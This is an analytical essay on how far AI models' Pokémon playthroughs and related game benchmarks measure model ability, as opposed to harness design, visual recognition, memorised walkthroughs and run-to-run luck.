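*Orak* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on several video games, found larger differences between models. Over three trials of Pokémon Red, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.3, DeepSeek-R1 75.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9. Gemini's lead over Claude was about twice the spread in Claude's own scores. GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and six small open models all scored zero. One of those small models still scored zero when given extra modules for planning and reflection, so a harness evidently needs a model that can use it. Because *Orak* repeated its trials,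 it is better evidence of which model was stronger than the informal notes are, but its scores don't show which would have finished the whole game sooner.

The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition that ran in the second half of 2025, came closest to varying both the model and the harness. Karten and colleagues had agents play the opening of Pokémon Emerald, as far as the first gym leader. Models without a harness wandered, repeated failed actions, got stuck in conversations and made effectively no progress. The researchers also gave game tools to Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are harnesses for programming, but these agents often lost track of their progress. The same kinds of model could finish the route with a harness that the organisers had built for Pokémon.

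The choice of model also mattered. On the organisers' harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. GPT-5.2 came in between. An average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes. The game kept running while the models thought, so some of this gap reflects how quickly each model produces text rather than how well it plans.

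Together, these tests rule out the claim that the runs measure only the harness. In the PokéAgent tests, the harness determined whether a capable model made any progress, and the model then made a large difference to how long it took. The tests also show why a result from one harness can't be treated as a measure of the model in general.

The competition entries show how much a developer can contribute. A team called Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash and finished in 2 hours 4 minutes, faster than the organisers' average with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Its harness included pictures of buildings the agent had to find and a guidebook with advice such as which first Pokémon to choose. Of the six teams that finished, Deepest used the fewest steps, 649, but came fifth on time. The winners, Heatz, went further by having a language model write scripts for each part of the route, then training neural networks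 to imitate and improve on them. Their agent finished in 40 minutes, with a trained network playing instead of the language model.

Karten and colleagues attribute some of their harness's success to a critic that detects poor play and prompts a new strategy, and they say the Pokémon streams had nothing like it. But Claude's and Gemini's harnesses both had critics by April 2025, so the critic alone can't explain the difference.

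### The harness as part of the agent

Defenders of the streams reply that a language model can't do long work of any kind without a harness. A coding agent also depends on tools, saved notes and instructions that people have improved after watching it fail. Zhang's first run is a reasonable demonstration of what a model can do with good engineering around it, and his changes resemble those a company would make to a product. This reply is a weaker defence of the charts that Anthropic and Google publicised, because those charts encouraged comparisons between models.

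A stronger reply is that Gemini later won with less help. By about March 2026 it had finished Blue with a harness roughly comparable to Claude's, without the minimap, the ready-made specialists or the labels showing which tiles it could walk on. It could still write Python programs to find routes. The win shows that later Gemini models didn't need the aids that made the first win controversial, but not how Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done without them. A vision-only run, such as Claude Fable 5's, gives the model even less help.

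Gemini's ability to write its own tools makes it harder to separate the model from the harness. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and others, 2026) studies a model that revises its harness as it plays. A co-author, posting as milkkarten, summarised the lesson as "Long-horizon embodied agency is a harness problem, not a model-scale problem." In the early Gemini runs, a person edited the harness. By the time Gemini played Crystal, the model was naming its own strategies, writing out tables to solve puzzles and turning tricks it had found into reusable tools. It finished that game without losing a battle.

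The slogan is stronger than this history supports. The models also improved between Blue and Crystal, and a model has to recognize what has been going wrong to write a useful tool mid-game. In Zhang's first run, he had to notice that Gemini couldn't manage the maze, then build something to help. If Gemini does this itself, any measure of its long-horizon agency should include that work. A fair comparison could start two models with the same few tools and count whatever they build as part of their play.

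## Eyesight, memorised knowledge and luck in the results

Even with the same harness, one model might get further than another because it recognised what was on the screen more accurately, had memorised more of a walkthrough or happened to turn the right way in a cave. A run's badge count doesn't separate these factors from long-horizon agency.

### The Victory Road switches

Pokémon Red's pictures are small and coarse, and the models of early 2025 could barely read them. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, puts this problem first, since a language model has to work out what the pixels mean before it can play anything. Bradshaw, who had watched both Claude and Gemini, suspected in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that poor eyesight was their main limitation, which would mean the early badge counts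 largely measured how well the models could see.

The boulder puzzles in Victory Road are the best test of this. The player has to push a boulder onto a floor switch, which looks like a small round mark on one tile. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 got stuck there, and Opus 4.7 got through. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), written mostly by a friend of Bradshaw's, attributes the difference to eyesight. On this account, Opus 4.5 couldn't see the switches and pushed boulders around blindly. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every tile it could reach, but each later puzzle had more tiles to try, and the model became less certain that there was a switch at all. Opus 4.7 could see the switches and work towards them.

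A viewer of the stream disagreed in the comments, blaming most of the trouble on poor reasoning and some on weak visual memory. As the viewer remembered it, Opus 4.6 did notice the odd tile, and even wondered whether it was a switch, but showed strangely little interest in it. It often mistook the tile for an item, and it tended to ignore items. When it found that the tile wasn't an item, it dismissed it as "floor decoration". Sometimes it thought of finding the right tile before pushing anything, then got distracted by a ladder and went back to bumping into walls to find hidden doors. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying up.

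The viewer was working from memory, and a model with a vague impression of the tile might reasonably have guessed that it was decoration. A better test would give Opus 4.6 the same puzzle again with one added line of text, saying either only that a certain tile looks different from the others or that the tile is a floor switch. If the model solved the puzzle with the first version, its problem was sight, but if it ignored the tile until the text called it a switch, it had failed to draw an obvious conclusion. The test would require a saved game and far fewer steps than a full run.

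Opus 4.7's run suggests that better sight was needed but wasn't enough. In one puzzle, the model's notes and saved screenshots showed a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

A model's expectations also affect what it sees. Opus 4.5 was especially prone to seeing things that weren't there when it thought it was near its goal. Opus 4.7 did this much less, but in Cerulean City it walked past a building labelled "Poké" because it took the blue roof to mean a shop. It had the colour right but was applying a convention from later Pokémon games, where shops have blue roofs and Pokémon Centers have red ones. In the colour version used on the streams, all the roofs in Cerulean are blue.

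### What the models already knew

More often, such knowledge helps. Players have written guides to Pokémon Red since the 1990s, and the training data of models trained on the internet includes them. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Gemini's first run got much further than an early Claude model's because Gemini had memorised the way out of Cerulean City, past a small tree on the east side. Later Claude models had memorised this too, along with the order of the plot and the rough locations of cave exits and important moves.

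This matters because much of a long task is deciding what to do next. An agent that loses its plan halfway through an unfamiliar project has to rebuild it from its notes, but in Pokémon Red it can recall a plan from its training even if its notes are poor.

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and announced that it had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, in a vision-only run. Anthropic said earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. The result was strong evidence that poor eyesight no longer prevented a model from finishing the game, but Anthropic did not publish the harness, step count, cost or number of attempts.

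Qingze Hu, a Pokémon fan who had already built a minimal harness, tried to reproduce the run that July. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes giving Fable 5 one screenshot per step and its own notes, with tools only for pressing buttons and rewriting the notes. Every 20 steps, the model summarised its recent history and the harness deleted the original. The game kept running while the model thought. Hu used a Chinese fan translation because it was the copy available, and told the model not to rely on anything it remembered about Pokémon games.

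Fable 5 earned its first badge after 1,785 steps, at a cost of $65.40. Hu was ready to publish this as a successful replication, then read the model's reasoning. At step 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in Viridian City. It didn't receive the parcel until step 219. Much later, Fable 5 recognised a minor trainer by his well-known line about shorts and tried to remember which Pokémon he had. It also used English place names, although the screen was in Chinese.

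The instruction to ignore memory probably could not have worked, because a model needs prior knowledge even to recognise a dialogue box. Fable 5 partly followed it by treating its memories as guesses until it saw them confirmed on screen. Hu argues more broadly that a vision-only run controls what the model receives during the game but not what it knew beforehand.

The note about the parcel proves that Fable 5 was recalling the plot, since the name couldn't have come from the screen, but it doesn't show how much the recall helped. The replication was also a single run that covered one of the eight badges, so it supports Anthropic's claim about the full game only indirectly. To find out how much the knowledge helped, Hu tried other games and another model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

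| Model and game | What the model knew, in Hu's judgement | Steps played | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, FireRed | Plot in detail | 2,000 | Past the first badge |
| Fable 5, Sapphire | Plot in detail | 2,000 | Second gym leader |
| Fable 5, Crystal | Outline | 763 | First route |
| Fable 5, Team Rocket Edition | Nothing | 2,000 | First mission |
| Kimi K3, FireRed | Outline of the plot, not the map | 1,999 | Viridian Forest, no badge |

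Team Rocket Edition is a fan-made game that reuses parts of FireRed but has its own story. Fable 5 taught itself a good deal while playing it. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan in its notes, trained its team and won the rematch. It had much more trouble finding its way. It walked past a Pokémon Center, and when a quest sent it back there hours later, it didn't connect the quest with the building it had seen. Hu estimates in *The Brave Wanderer* that it got as far as a human would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It also used the word "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed.

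So walkthroughs may have made Fable 5 about three times as fast, but the estimate is rough. Hu acknowledges that the fan game begins with a much harder maze than FireRed does. The harness may also have differed slightly, because Hu had loosened the instructions about notes and button presses before the Sapphire run. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu attributes most of that run's speed to those changes. Fable 5 earned the first badge at about step 1,110. Crystal is also a weak comparison, since guides to it are plentiful and Fable 5 failed on one awkward stretch of ledges. As a better test, Hu has proposed rearranging FireRed's map but keeping its graphics, so that the model would go the wrong way if it relied on memory.

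### Why knowing the plot wasn't enough

Earlier models were also trained on walkthroughs, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got lost in Mt. Moon for days. Some Claude models have mentioned a key on the fifth floor of Silph Co., where Opus 4.5 searched for weeks. The models also seem to have memorised almost nothing about solving individual puzzles.

Karten and colleagues argue that such knowledge inflates game results less than ordinary test scores. A model that has seen an exam question before can repeat the answer, but one that has read that a cave's exit is in the east still has to get there through a long series of decisions with only part of the map in view. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark built from adventure games, gives a small example. It quizzed two models about the games and found signs of memorised or invented content in three of GPT-4o's ten answers and none of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.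 Yet GPT-4o played worse than Claude overall, and in one case it knew what to do but failed to do it in the game.

Another limit of knowing the story is that a model can still lose track of how far it has got. Kimi K3 predicted the parcel errand before the game mentioned it, then completed it. But when it rewrote its notes, it left out the delivery, and it walked back to do the errand again. The repeat used up roughly 470 steps, as Hu recounts in *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*. K3 finally realised that it must be past the beginning of the story because it already had two Pokémon.

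The early failures are therefore hard to blame on a lack of knowledge. Knowledge of the game did little for models that couldn't cross a maze or keep accurate notes, but it helped more as models got better at acting on it, so the objection about memorised knowledge counts most against recent successes such as Fable 5's.

Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports on a September 2026 run in which Jev, a decision model rather than a language model, finished the game in under a week by choosing from lists of options. Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. Mathiesen jokes on the run's own page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". Finishing the game requires much less of the player when something else supplies the route.

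Some people suspect that Anthropic deliberately trained its models on Pokémon because the stream was good publicity. When a commenter suggested this about Opus 4.7, another replied that Anthropic would surely have done it sooner and that the improvement had been gradual. Hu had the same suspicion about Fable 5 but no evidence, and suggested quizzing models from several companies on obscure details of FireRed. If they could all answer correctly, ordinary web text would be enough to explain their knowledge.

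### One run per model

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can play the same part of a game very differently each time. Claude's time in the Mt. Moon cave varied greatly between attempts, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. Gemini failed one visit to the Safari Zone because it had no room left to carry a vital item. This seems only partly due to luck, because an earlier decision to throw something away would have changed the result, but a careful player checks for space.

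Opus 4.7, by contrast, may have been lucky. Dig is a move that takes the player out of a cave, and leaving Victory Road resets its boulder puzzles. Earlier Claude models lost hours of work by using Dig when they were confused. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches the move, its team was full and none of its Pokémon could learn it. It later threw the item away to make room. One viewer counted this as a lucky break. Another thought Dig would have done no more than waste time, because Opus 4.7 kept good notes on the puzzles and solved each of them several times anyway. The second view seems more likely, but a single run can't rule out the first.

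The best measurement of luck comes from Karten and colleagues' tests on a shared harness, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest. Those runs covered only the opening of one game. If full games vary as much, a twofold difference between two runs, as in Gemini's two playthroughs of Pokémon Blue, could be mostly chance.

Luck doesn't even out over a game's thousands of decisions, because a few obstacles take up most of the time. Opus 4.5's total, for example, depended mainly on how soon it stumbled on the keys in Silph Co. and the Cinnabar mansion.

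Bradshaw estimated in April 2025 that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs. The average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run, which would be enough to tell a large improvement from luck. But each playthrough took weeks, so ten in a row would have taken perhaps a year, and the companies would have released new models by then. Running them in parallel would have been faster but no cheaper. Even in 2026, Hu put the price of one full vision-only playthrough of FireRed in the low thousands of dollars, so ten would cost at least $10,000 per model.

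With so few runs, it is also hard to tell whether a change to the harness has worked. The day after Kimi K3's detour, Hu ran the model again with a new instruction that anything it left out of its notes would be forgotten. This time it marked the parcel as delivered and moved on. Hu thought the new wording was responsible, but conceded that one run before the change and one after weren't enough to be sure, especially since the two runs began with different Pokémon.

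Single runs are better evidence of what a model can't do than of how fast it plays. Through most of 2025, successive Claude models got stuck at the same two obstacles, which is unlikely to have been bad luck.

Shorter tests are easier to repeat. *SpeedrunBench*, published in October 2026, measures how much game time a model needs to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes at the Game Boy's 60 frames per second. GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. Kimi K3 never reached the badge. A badge count would have scored the other three models equally. The test ends before Mt. Moon, so it leaves out the kind of place where earlier models lost most of their time.

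### Less familiar games

*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* suggests looking for a less well-known game that perhaps depends less on eyesight. People have tried several, including the strategy game Civilization V and the card game Slay the Spire, in which the cards and map change each time, so there is no fixed route to memorise. Anthropic used Slay the Spire to test memory at Fable 5's launch. Letting the model save notes in files improved its play three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Testing each model with and without notes isolates their effect, which the streams never did. But Anthropic gave only ratios, so the actual improvement may be small.

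GPT-4o evidently knew something about a few of the games in *FlashAdventure*, although they are less famous than Pokémon. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by using newly written text games with hidden rules, some of them counterintuitive, so no walkthrough covers them and there are no pictures to misread. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same, so an agent can't succeed just by repeating what worked before. Agents learned rules from experience but struggled to turn them into a good strategy. GPT-4o had the same trouble with facts it had memorised, which suggests that models have difficulty acting on knowledge wherever it comes from. However, the benchmark tests learning over repeated attempts, while Pokémon tests whether a model can keep going through one very long attempt.

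Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to repeating runs. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. At that rate, ten playthroughs would take ten days and cost less than $6,000. Portal is famous and has plenty of guides, however, so repeating the run wouldn't rule out memorised knowledge.

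None of these games has drawn an audience like Pokémon's, which could still bring in a thousand viewers late on a Friday night. This weakens the evidence, because viewers catch details that a table of scores would not record. Pokémon viewers remembered that Opus 4.6 had dismissed the switch as decoration, and they noticed that Opus 4.7 had thrown Dig away.
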